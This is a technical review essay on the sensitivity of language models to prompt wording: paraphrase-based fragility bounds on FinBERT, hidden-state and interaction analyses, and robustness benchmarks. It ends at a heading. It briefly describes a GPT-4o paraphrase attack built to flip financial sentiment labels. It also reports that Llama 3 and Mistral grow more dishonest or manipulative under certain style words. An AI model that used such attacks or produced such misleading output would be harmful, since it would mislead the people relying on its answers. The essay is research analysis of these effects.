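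A large ratio can mean that the target is too sensitive to wording or that the proxy is not sensitive enough to meaning, and we can't tell which from the two matrices. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example with a sentence about a polar bear study and the fight against obesity. Under the embedding model e5-base-v2, the sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a paraphrase and 0.97 with its negation. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the paraphrase is 0.35 away and the negation is 0.24 away. A meaning budget of 0.3 would therefore admit the negation and exclude the paraphrase.

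Text encoders are also insensitive to antonyms, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes. If a proxy assigns almost no difference in meaning to "rose" and "fell" in financial news, swapping the two words gives a high ratio, even though a classifier's output should change. Maximising the ratio favours such swaps, because the ratio is largest where $u^TBu$ is small.

With images, people can check the proxy directly. Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the same ratio to find the image distortions on which two models of vision differ most. Experimenters increase the distortion in a photograph until people notice it, then compare people's thresholds with the models'. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) extended the method to more than two models in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*. They tested it on four simple models of early visual processing,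 scaling a pair of distortions until a given model was equally sensitive to both. For two of the models, one distortion was obvious to people and the other was invisible, so these models were poor proxies for human vision.

This test doesn't work for text, because the computed direction usually doesn't lead to a sentence one could show a reader. People can judge only the paraphrases that a search finds.

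### When a movement changes the answer

The target's representation can move a long way without changing the answer, because the answer depends on only one direction in it. In a classifier with a linear last layer, the answer score is $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the representation, $b$ is a constant and $w$ is the difference between the weight matrix rows for the two competing answers. When $w$ and $b$ are scaled so that $w$ has length one, $|s|$ is the distance from $h$ to the boundary where the answer changes, called the margin, $\gamma$.

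Let $a = J_M^Tw$, the gradient of the score with respect to the rewording. To first order, a rewording $u$ changes the score by $a \cdot u$. The largest change that the budget allows is

$$\max_{u^TBu \le \eta^2} |a \cdot u| = \eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}, \qquad \Sigma_w = a^TB^{-1}a$$

The step that achieves it is proportional to $B^{-1}a$. Multiplying by $B^{-1}$ stretches the gradient along directions that cost little meaning and shrinks it along those that cost a lot. In the linear model, the answer can flip exactly when

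$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w} > \gamma$$

The loan example again has a budget of 0.1, and the margin is now 0.4. The outcome depends on which part of the representation determines the answer:

| What determines the answer | $\Sigma_w$ | Largest movement | Flips? | Smallest budget for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output only | 1 | 0.10 | no | 0.40 |
| Equal mix of the two | 13 | 0.36 | no | 0.11 |
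| Second output only | 25 | 0.50 | yes | 0.08 |

In the top row, reordering the fields still moves the representation by 0.5, but that movement doesn't affect the answer. An auditor who ranked changes by $\lambda^*$ would therefore focus on a harmless one.

Since $\Sigma_w$ is never greater than $\lambda^*$, a margin of at least $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ rules out a flip in any direction $w$. The margin can fall below this threshold even when the budget is too small for a flip. In the top row, the margin of 0.4 is less than $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$, but a flip would take four times the available budget.

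The last column of the table is $Z = \gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, the smallest budget at which the linear model predicts a flip. Unlike $\lambda^*$, $Z$ doesn't change if someone stretches the coordinates of the hidden representation, because the score stays the same. Sorting texts by increasing $Z$ orders them from most to least fragile.

This analysis is first-order, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also bound the error from omitting higher-order terms. If $\beta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B$, a rewording within the budget can be as long as $\eta/\sqrt\beta$. The error from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it is at most proportional to $\eta^2/\beta$. An insensitive proxy therefore inflates the ratio and also permits steps so long that the linear estimate fails.

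A random sample of texts can be used to estimate the share whose $Z$ is below a given budget. With 190 texts, the estimate is within 0.10 of the true share at all budgets simultaneously, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the classifier is fixed in advance. If the classifier is chosen using the same texts, the paper proves a bound whose complexity term grows with the number of dimensions in the representation, so a useful guarantee would need far more data.

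The share of texts whose answers can flip is not quite the same as the share on which a rewording causes an error, because flipping a wrong answer may correct it. For labeled data, the paper therefore also defines an adjusted margin, the score in favour of the correct label minus $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. A text the classifier gets wrong has a negative adjusted margin and counts as an error however it is reworded.

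### Two versions of the FinBERT test

The paper's experiments use FinBERT, a BERT-based model that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. The proxy is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small Sentence-BERT model that turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers. The researchers drew 200 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a labeled collection, using only sentences whose labels all annotators agreed on. They kept the 190 that FinBERT labeled correctly, so that any change of label would be a new error. The answer score is the logit of the correct class minus the higher of the other two logits.

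The researchers needed to make wording continuous and tried two ways of doing so. The soft-token version replaces each token's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. FinBERT and the proxy share a vocabulary, so both can use the same weights. At the starting point, the original token has 99.994% of the weight. A softmax produces the weights from one number per vocabulary entry at each position, or over 900,000 numbers for a 30-token sentence. For each sentence, the researchers chose 32 random directions in this space and computed both Jacobians along them by automatic differentiation.

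Unlike a paraphrase, a random direction of this kind adds small amounts of thousands of unrelated words. The largest ratio within 32 such directions could also be far below the largest ratio overall.

The other version starts from real paraphrases, generated by an attack described in *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024). The attack prompts GPT-4o and uses embedding similarity to keep the meaning close while the sentence structure varies. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a blog post by tommijohnsen, illustrates the idea with an example in which "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" becomes "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". The rewording omits the percentage, but a reader can work it out from the two amounts.

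After discarding near-duplicates and paraphrases that were too far from the original in the proxy's embedding, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari had a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence, for 185 sentences. Each paraphrase corresponds to one coordinate of $u$. Its columns in $J_M$ and $J_P$ are the measured displacements of the two models' embeddings from the original sentence to that paraphrase, so this version requires no differentiation. It assumes that displacements add up, so that half of one paraphrase's displacement plus half of another's is also an available change.

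### How well the linear model did

The inequality $\Sigma_w \le \lambda^*$ held for every sentence in both versions, which mainly confirms that the code works, since algebra guarantees it. The median ratio of $\lambda^*$ to $\Sigma_w$ was about 110 with soft tokens and 30 with paraphrases. These are ratios of squared movements, so the worst movement of the representation was typically 11 times the worst movement of the answer score with soft tokens and 5 times with paraphrases. A guarantee based on $\lambda^*$ would need a margin larger by the same factor, and it was nearly useless on these data.

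To test the linear estimate, the researchers moved each soft-token sentence in the direction that should flip it and compared the predicted change in score with the true one. The two agreed closely up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the true change was smaller than predicted, because the linear estimate keeps growing while a mixture of token embeddings can't leave the region the vocabulary spans.

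In the paraphrase version, no paraphrase was closer to its original than about 0.25. That is roughly eight times the linear estimate's range of 0.03, but the ratio is only a rough indication because the two numbers come from different set-ups. According to the paper, budgets are fractions of the median distance between a sentence and its paraphrases, so 0.25 would be a quarter of the typical distance. The 0.03 comes from a special soft-token run that gave the original token only 42% of the weight, because at 99.994% the softmax was too flat for the test to work. That run therefore started from a blend of words instead of the actual sentence. Removing near-duplicates may also have raised the minimum distance for paraphrases. The experiment provides no evidence that the linear estimate from soft tokens holds over distances as large as those of real paraphrases, and substitution tests on other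 models give reason to doubt it.

The linear model predicted many more flips than the paraphrases produced. These are the highest shares that each method reached over the range of budgets:

| Method | Share of sentences that flip |
|---|---|
| 4 paraphrases per sentence, chosen at random | 0.11 |
| 25 paraphrases per sentence, chosen at random | 0.31 |
| All available paraphrases | 0.39 |
| Linear model built from the paraphrases | 0.97 |
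| Linear model built from soft tokens | 0.76 |

The share of flips was still rising with the number of paraphrases, so a longer search would probably have found more. But part of the gap comes from the assumption that displacements can be added and scaled. Suppose two paraphrases each lie about 0.30 from a sentence under the proxy, but only 0.03 from each other. One lowers the score by 0.6 and the other by 0.3, so if the score starts at 1, neither flips the answer. Subtracting the second displacement from the first gives a change of size 0.03 that lowers the score by 0.3. The linear model can multiply this change by ten, to a size of 0.30, which lowers the score by 3. It therefore predicts a flip, even though no sentence corresponds to the multiplied change.

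The 0.39 figure presumably overstates how often ordinary rewording changes FinBERT's answer, because the paraphrases came from a method designed to fool financial sentiment models. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also do not report having human readers check the paraphrases, so some of the 0.39 may come from sentences whose sentiment really changed.

### Does the smallest predicted budget identify fragile sentences?

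The paper's main claim about $Z$ is that it ranks sentences by fragility. In the paraphrase version, $Z$ separated sentences that flipped within the median budget from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91. Among sentences that flipped, the rank correlation between $Z$ and the distance to the nearest paraphrase that flipped the answer was 0.58. So $Z$ was good at identifying which sentences would flip but only moderately good at ordering them by how much rewording they needed.

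The paper reports that correlation over 184 of the 185 sentences, although the search found flips for only 39% of them. The two figures would be compatible if the correlation included flips at any distance and the search counted only those within the budgets tested, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Both results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers computed $Z$ from the same paraphrases whose flips it was supposed to predict. The calculation already uses how far each paraphrase moves FinBERT's score and how far that paraphrase is from the original. A fairer test would compute $Z$ from half of a sentence's paraphrases and predict flips among the other half.

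It would also compare $Z$ with the plain margin. $Z$ is the margin divided by $\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, and a sentence that FinBERT barely classifies as positive is easy to flip whatever the geometry. The paper doesn't report how well the margin does alone, so we can't tell how much the two Jacobians contribute to the AUC of 0.91.

In every case, $Z$ was smaller than the distance at which a real paraphrase first flipped the answer. The authors attribute this to the saturation they saw with soft tokens, but the paraphrase version has a simpler explanation. The linear model reproduces each real paraphrase exactly and also allows many combinations of them, so the smallest budget it finds for beating the nearest rival class can hardly exceed the budget the best single paraphrase needs. The authors sensibly recommend using $Z$ to decide which sentences to examine first, not to predict how much rewording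 a flip requires.

### What a failed search proves

A single paraphrase that stays within the budget and flips the answer proves that the model is fragile at that sentence, as long as the paraphrase keeps the meaning. A reader can check this by running the model once and comparing the two sentences, without relying on any linear estimate.

If 35 paraphrases leave the answer unchanged, we know only that none of those 35 flips it. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this limitation. If a search had found no flips in any of 190 randomly chosen sentences, we could be 95% confident that it would find flips in fewer than 1.6% of similar sentences, but a better search might find flips in most of them.

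A failed search would prove more if the candidates left no large gaps among the permitted rewordings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari quantify this for the linear model. If every rewording within a budget of $\eta - \delta$ has a candidate within distance $\delta$, as measured by the proxy, then the search finds a movement of at least $(\eta - 2\delta)\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. When $\delta$ is a tenth of the budget $\eta$, a failed search rules out flips within 80% of that budget.

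The number of candidates this takes grows exponentially with the number of independent directions. Each candidate covers a ball of radius $\delta$, and together these balls have to cover a ball of radius $\eta - \delta$. With $\delta = \eta/10$, the large ball has nine times the radius of the small ones, so covering it in $q$ dimensions takes at least $9^q$ candidates. That is 81 for two directions and about $3 \times 10^{30}$ for the 32 directions of the soft-token version.

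The paper also proves that enough random candidates will probably cover the ball, but the proof requires a sampler that can produce any point in the ball. The result doesn't apply to a paraphrase generator because it produces separate sentences.

If only one answer score matters, the search can concentrate on the direction $B^{-1}a$, where the score changes most for a given change in meaning. In the linear model, a single candidate where this line reaches the budget limit achieves the full movement $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. Candidates at shorter distances are useful when the true response levels off. Sentences near this line are hard to find, and the FinBERT paraphrases left almost all of it unexplored. The researchers measured the largest gap between neighbouring paraphrases along this direction. The median gap was as long as the whole budget at budgets below about 0.35, and still 83% of the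 budget at larger ones.

### Applying the method to larger models

FinBERT is small but accurate on this kind of text. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) tested it on 4,846 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, including many on which annotators had disagreed. FinBERT labeled 89% correctly, compared with 80% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. High accuracy on the original sentences evidently didn't prevent flips under rewording, and we can't infer from the larger models' lower accuracy whether they would flip more or less often.

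The soft-token version would be hard to transfer to most language models because it requires the target and the proxy to share a vocabulary, which the paraphrase version does not. For a yes-or-no question, the paraphrase version needs only the change in the target's logit gap for each paraphrase, which takes one forward pass, and the proxy's embeddings of the same texts. These give $a$ and $B$, and therefore $\Sigma_w$ and $Z$, with no access to the target's internals beyond its logits. For a loan application with 35 paraphrases, the calculation would take 36 runs of the model, including one for the original, and would show whether any paraphrase flips the decision and how the application's fragility compares with that of others.

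## Why do two wordings of one question get different answers?

When a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question, some difference between the prompts has survived through the network to the output. Liu and Chu try to explain why this happens so often with a first-order estimate at the hidden states. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden vectors that the two prompts produce at some layer, and let $p(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the right answer $y$ given such a vector. To first order, the log probability changes by the dot product of its gradient with $h_1 - h_0$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so, approximately,

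$$|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\|\,\|h_1 - h_0\|$$

Liu and Chu argue that language models separate the hidden states of equivalent prompts, which allows the answers to differ. If those hidden states were nearly identical, the right-hand side would be close to zero and the answers would have to agree.

### Distances between equivalent prompts

The eleven models are three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen1.5, and two of Llama 3.2. The largest are Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen1.5 4B. The researchers drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and 500 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of open-ended tasks. They put the multiple-choice questions into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question:" followed by the question and its options.

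For Llama 3.2 3B on school science questions, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to offset this, so the bound rose with depth, as it did in the other models and datasets.

For contrast, Liu and Chu trained an image classifier, ResNet-101, on small photographs in ten classes. The average distance between images of the same class fell through the first three of its four stages and rose in the last. They conclude that the classifier succeeds by grouping similar inputs, and that language models do not do this and have to learn each wording separately.

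However, the two sets of distances aren't comparable. The researchers scaled every image vector to length one before measuring, and two vectors of length one can't be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is therefore possible only between unscaled vectors. A language model's running vector tends to grow longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two such vectors can rise while the angle between them stays the same. At an angle of 30 degrees, two vectors are about 1 apart if each has length 2, and about 70 apart if each has length 135.

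Testing whether wordings of one question cluster also requires measuring the distance between prompts that ask different questions. If such prompts were 200 apart in the last layer, two wordings of one question that were 70 apart would be fairly tightly clustered.

### What a large bound can explain

The rise in the bound itself can't come from a uniform scaling of the hidden states, because multiplying them by some factor divides the gradient by the same factor. But the left-hand side of the inequality depends only on the two prompts' answer probabilities, which are the same whichever layer we use for the calculation. The rise therefore only means that the bound gets looser with depth.

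The bound is loose because it leaves out the angle between the gradient and the difference in hidden states. In the toy model with two inputs, a step of 5 along the second coordinate leaves the probability of A unchanged, but the bound for that step is 2.7. In the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, which would make the bound about 55 times too large. Differences between prompts aren't random directions, so the true factor could be much smaller, and measuring the cosine would show how large it is.

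The derivation also assumes that equivalent prompts have hidden states close together, and so drops the higher-order terms, but the experiments then report the opposite. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. Word substitutions already make such estimates less reliable, and without the dropped terms the right-hand side isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit.

Within each series of models, those with a lower average bound switched between right and wrong answers less often when the template changed. This is encouraging, but each series has only two or three models, and a straight line fits any two models perfectly.

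The most direct experiment overwrites one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer, then runs the remaining layers as usual. For Qwen1.5 4B on the science questions, the average difference in the log probability of the right answer was 2.49 without the intervention, or a twelvefold difference in probability. Overwriting the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the log probability difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73. The same pattern appeared in all the models.

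Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity, but their procedure almost guarantees some reduction. Overwriting the entire state at any layer would make the output difference exactly zero in any model, because the remaining layers would receive identical inputs. The nonzero results suggest that they replaced only the vector at the last position, so later layers still received the original prompt's vectors at the other positions. The intervention also removes the whole difference between the two vectors, including the part along the gradient. Removing only that part, and then everything except that part, would show whether the length of the difference matters or only its direction.

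### Typos, layout and synonyms

The researchers also measured how far different kinds of edit moved the hidden states. They changed one to three words or characters at a time, using keyboard typos, layout changes such as extra spaces and flipped capitals, or synonyms from GPT-5.4. In most models and datasets, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by layout changes and then synonyms. This is probably because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym swap leaves most tokens intact.

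The paper's main text reports that shifting or reordering the template's words moves the hidden states more than swapping in synonyms does. The appendix reports the reverse for every model and dataset, so the comparison remains unresolved.

### Does the template matter more than the question?

Liu and Chu also fitted a regression that predicts the next token's logit from the question and the template, which is the wording around the question, such as "Please answer". The template explained more of the variance than the question did in every model except the two smaller GPT-2s. It would be worrying if a model's choice of answer also depended more on the template than on the question.

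A milder explanation for the result is that the templates end differently. Four of the 12 end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token, while several others stop after the last option, where a line break is just as natural. The logit of the right letter can therefore differ greatly between these templates even if the model ranks A, B, C and D in the same order under all of them. The regression would be more informative about the model's answers if it predicted the logit gap between the options.

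Comparing templates by their average scores can also hide sensitivity. If one template gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second right, both score 50%, even though the choice of template decides the outcome on each question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much sensitivity is hidden this way in Llama and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which he had fine-tuned in several ways. On average, 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst templates disappeared when he compared the templates' overall scores instead. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the figure was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

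So there is often no best wording to find. A template that helps with one loan application may hurt with the next.

Training on many wordings doesn't remove the problem, and Sadrieh looked at why. For Llama 3.2 1B, he computed a separate training gradient for each wording, this time with respect to the model's parameters. At least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. Five unrelated gradients would disagree on 94% of parameters, so 57% is less conflict than chance would produce. The conflict still seems to matter, because combining the gradients in a way that discards the minority direction roughly halved the variation per question in the two small models. It gave no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which he trained by adjusting a small set of added weights.

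### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for the cause in how a model combines words. Their answer score $v$ is the log odds of the right answer, which equals the logit gap when there are only two possible answers. They mask different subsets of the words and compute what each combination adds beyond its parts. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

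$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with both masked. In "He is a green hand", an old phrase for a beginner, "green" might raise the score for "beginner" by 0.2 and "hand" by 0.1, while both together raise it by 1.5. Their interaction is then 1.2. Larger sets of words follow the same pattern of alternating signs, and adding all the interactions to $v(\varnothing)$ gives back the original score.

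One example is a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model seems to have no longer applied the negation.

Across several models, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign when the answer changed, and fewer than 7% kept a similar value. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so the way the words contribute to an answer can change a lot without changing the answer.

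Qin and colleagues then scored 50 open models by how much their interactions changed between templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. They found four things that go with lower sensitivity:

- fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue;
- a larger model within the same series;
- a dense design, which uses all the parameters for every token, rather than a mixture of experts, which uses only some;
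- worked examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit coming from the first.

Dense models still had an advantage when the number of parameters in use was similar. The effect of examples is consistent with the template problem described above, since one example is enough to show that the answer should be a letter. The results also held on open-ended tasks and under paraphrasing.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words. Interactions among many words were the most sensitive and improved least, which the researchers interpret as a difficulty in learning complex patterns. However, much of this difference could come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four model outputs, and one among eight words combines 256. If each output changed independently by about 0.1, the two-word interaction would change by about 0.2 and the eight-word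 interaction by about 1.6. The method searches for a sparse set of interactions, which may reduce this effect, but the comparison still needs a correction for it.

The sensitivity score has a similar weakness. It divides each change by the average size of the two values, so any reversal of sign gets the maximum of 2, however small the interaction. All 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. The score fell as the models' answers became more consistent, so it can be used to rank models, but it is less useful for measuring how unstable their reasoning is.

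### Vague instructions

Wording can also matter because the instruction leaves something open. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. One model, Qwen-plus, responded to all 132,000 prompts, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less spread between their variants:

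$$\text{mean} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

The paper calls this a scaling law, but damaged prompts alone could produce it. Three of the five rewriting methods add unrelated background, vagueness or typos, and they presumably account for six of the 11 prompts in each group. If the other five score 93.6 and these six score $d$ points less, the mean falls by $0.55d$ and the standard deviation is $0.50d$, so the slope is −1.1. The close match may be a coincidence, but we would expect a line like this if some rewrites simply make the task harder. Many of these rewrites also don't preserve the prompt's meaning, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

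Its findings about vocabulary are more useful. Technical terms and explicit instructions such as "compare and contrast" were more common in the prompts with high, stable scores, though this could reflect the kind of task, since programming requests contain more technical terms. When Xie and colleagues had a program add such phrases to prompts, the variance of the scores on code generation fell by 40.7%. The method reduces sensitivity by making the request more specific. For example, "validate function parameters" leaves less to interpret than "check the inputs". The result therefore can't show that a model would answer two equally specific requests the same way.

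### How sensitive are current large models?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide the best broad evidence on larger models in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and, for each type of edit, recorded the largest fall in accuracy that any one edit caused. The table gives the average fall in percentage points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word damage | Added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
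|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaging words lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing did in every row, which agrees with the hidden-state distances in small models. Larger model size helped most against padding and added text, and very little against typos. Paraphrasing had a small effect, but the test may understate it because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions.

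Average accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues estimate that differences between prompts for the same question account for over 25% of the variance in correctness for the two commercial models and about half for most open ones. They ran each prompt once, so these shares include any random variation between runs.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points. But in the worst case, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across wordings on 23% of questions, and at least two wordings received different grades on up to 47% of questions. People checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent. A few faulty paraphrases could inflate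 the 47% figure, but they would rarely change a majority grade.

The paraphrase baseline is how often harmless rewording changes a model's answer. If changing an applicant's name flips 5% of a model's loan decisions, and rewording the form also flips 5%, the name may have no special effect.

The effect of wording looks far larger when a model must answer every version of a problem correctly. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% under every wording. This is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 21 versions would get all of them right only 34% of the time.

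Thakur and colleagues also conclude that better models depend more on wording, because they lose more correct answers than they gain. But a model that already answers 95% of questions correctly can gain at most 5 points. GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest model on these problems, lost 60% of its originally correct answers under at least one rewording, while Mistral 7B lost 94%, so by that measure the stronger model is less fragile. Thakur and colleagues haven't had people check the rewordings either. In their own example of a failure, the quoted part of the rewording leaves out the measurements needed to solve the problem, and Phi-4 replies that there is too little information.

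Rewordings that change the logical form seem harder for large models than plain paraphrase. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across reformulations in only 86.6% of cases. Changing a sentence to the passive voice was the easiest test for most models. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shuffling the premises of a puzzle changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. These rewrites include converse statements, such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B", and it takes a small inference to recognize that the two are equivalent.

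More reasoning does not reliably make answers consistent across wordings. It raised the consistency of GPT-5.4-mini on the logic questions from 60.3% to 85.4% but did not improve GPT-5.4 overall. In a test of judging robots' actions from images, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 more stable under paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash score texts on differently designed rating scales, and extra reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of the design. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful word damage caused an average loss of 2.79 points, which fell to 2.38 when the model wrote out its reasoning.

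Results for longer answers depend on what is measured. In *AlienBench* (2026), which rates the structural novelty of a model's output, Mistral Large 4 was the most affected model, with average scores from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of one open-ended prompt. By contrast, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average similarity scores of 0.93 to 0.97 for answers to questions about bird flu, across repeated runs and five reformulations that asked for different styles of reasoning. These similarity scores come from a sentence-embedding model, though, so two answers could score 0.95 and still give opposite advice.

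## What hidden dependence on incidental features has been found?

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changes many answers, so showing that a model depends on one particular feature, such as a name, requires a careful comparison. The best-supported case is a small effect of gender, which *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found by swapping the gendered words in short biographies. Gradients have pointed to other dependences, but researchers have confirmed only some of them by editing the input.

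### A political label and a place name

Liu and colleagues applied Semantic Scope, the gradient norm of one token's logit, to Llama 3.2 1B as it predicted a person's politics. The method attributed the prediction "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South", which they present as a sign of possible political bias. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single illustration and a gradient alone, with no edit to check it.

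The score doesn't show whether "Columbia" makes "liberal" more or less likely. Like any gradient of a single logit, it may also partly reflect a shift shared by all the logits, which softmax cancels. A better test would replace "Columbia" with the names of other universities and measure the change in the gap between the logits for "liberal" and "conservative".

Whether a confirmed effect is a fault depends on the model's task. A model predicting the next word of a sentence about someone's politics will use any clues in the text, and a place may be informative. The same association would be a fault in a model deciding whether to give that person a loan.

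### Style words with side effects

Someone who asks for an "enthusiastic" report wants the word to change the tone but not the accuracy. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for style words with effects that people don't expect. Their method, TED (Thesaurus Error Detector), uses gradients to choose pairs of words and then tests the pairs on real prompts:

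1. Have the model respond to a prompt that contains a style word, such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats".
2. Remove the style word from the prompt. Compute the gradient of the log probability of the enthusiastic article with respect to the embedding of the first token the user typed.
3. Average this gradient over 100 prompts. The result is a vector for "enthusiastic", the direction of embedding change that would make enthusiastic articles more likely.
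4. Do the same for the other style words and compute the cosine between each pair of vectors. A high cosine suggests that the two words change the output in similar ways.
5. Ask people whether they would expect a request for one quality to produce more of the other.
6. Keep the pairs where the vectors and the people disagree, and test them on 100 prompts.

The vectors for two words may nearly coincide when people expect the words to be unrelated, as with "enthusiastic" and "dishonest", or point in different directions when people expect them to be related, as with "thorough" and "detailed".

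The tests covered Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For Llama 3, two words counted as similar if their cosine was at least 0.98. Three people labeled each candidate pair, and the researchers used a label only if all three agreed.

In the final step, GPT-4 compared the response to the prompt with the style word against the response to the prompt without it. The success rate of the pair "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic response more dishonest. As a baseline, the researchers tested pairs that people also considered unconnected but that they had chosen without gradients. The table gives the results for unexpected side effects, with up to 30 pairs per row and method:

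| Task | Model | Average success, baseline | Average success, TED | Pairs above 90%, baseline | Pairs above 90%, TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing its own answers | Mistral 7B | 44% | 71% | 13% | 23% |
| Editing its own answers | Llama 3 8B | 43% | 86% | 7% | 57% |
| Writing articles and reports | Mistral 7B | 37% | 67% | 10% | 40% |
| Writing articles and reports | Llama 3 8B | 48% | 80% | 10% | 57% |

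If a style word had no effect on the other quality, GPT-4 would pick the predicted response at most about half the time, because ties count as failures. The baseline averages are therefore close to chance, and the gradients clearly improved the choice of pairs. TED was less successful at finding expected effects that failed to appear, with average success rates between 28% and 62%. The standard error of the 62% figure suggests it comes from only two pairs.

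When Llama 3 wrote articles and reports, asking for "enthusiastic" text made the text more dishonest on 97% of prompts, and asking for "humorous" text made it more inaccurate on all of them. In one enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, Llama 3 wrote that the telescope had detected water vapor in the atmosphere of Mars. The editing task copies a step of Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model revises its own answers to fit a list of principles and then learns from the revisions. In that task, asking Mistral to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from such a list, made its answers more manipulative on 85% of prompts.

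The 97% means that the enthusiastic article was usually the more dishonest of the two, not that 97% of the enthusiastic articles contained lies. A slight exaggeration could be enough to make an article the more dishonest one. GPT-4's judgments seem reliable as comparisons. Three people agreed on 75% of 200 examples, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97% of those.

The test for a particular pair still lacks a control for the effect of other style words. If "formal" and "detailed" also made articles more dishonest than a prompt with no style word, the effect wouldn't be specific to "enthusiastic". The baseline pairs don't settle this because they involve many other qualities.

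The gradient also can't establish which word causes which effect, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, but the words' effects may not be. Jones and colleagues suggest that asking for "intelligent" text always makes it "engaging", but asking for "engaging" text doesn't always make it "intelligent". TED's conclusions therefore depend on the final test, which edits real prompts.

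### Names and numbers in arithmetic problems

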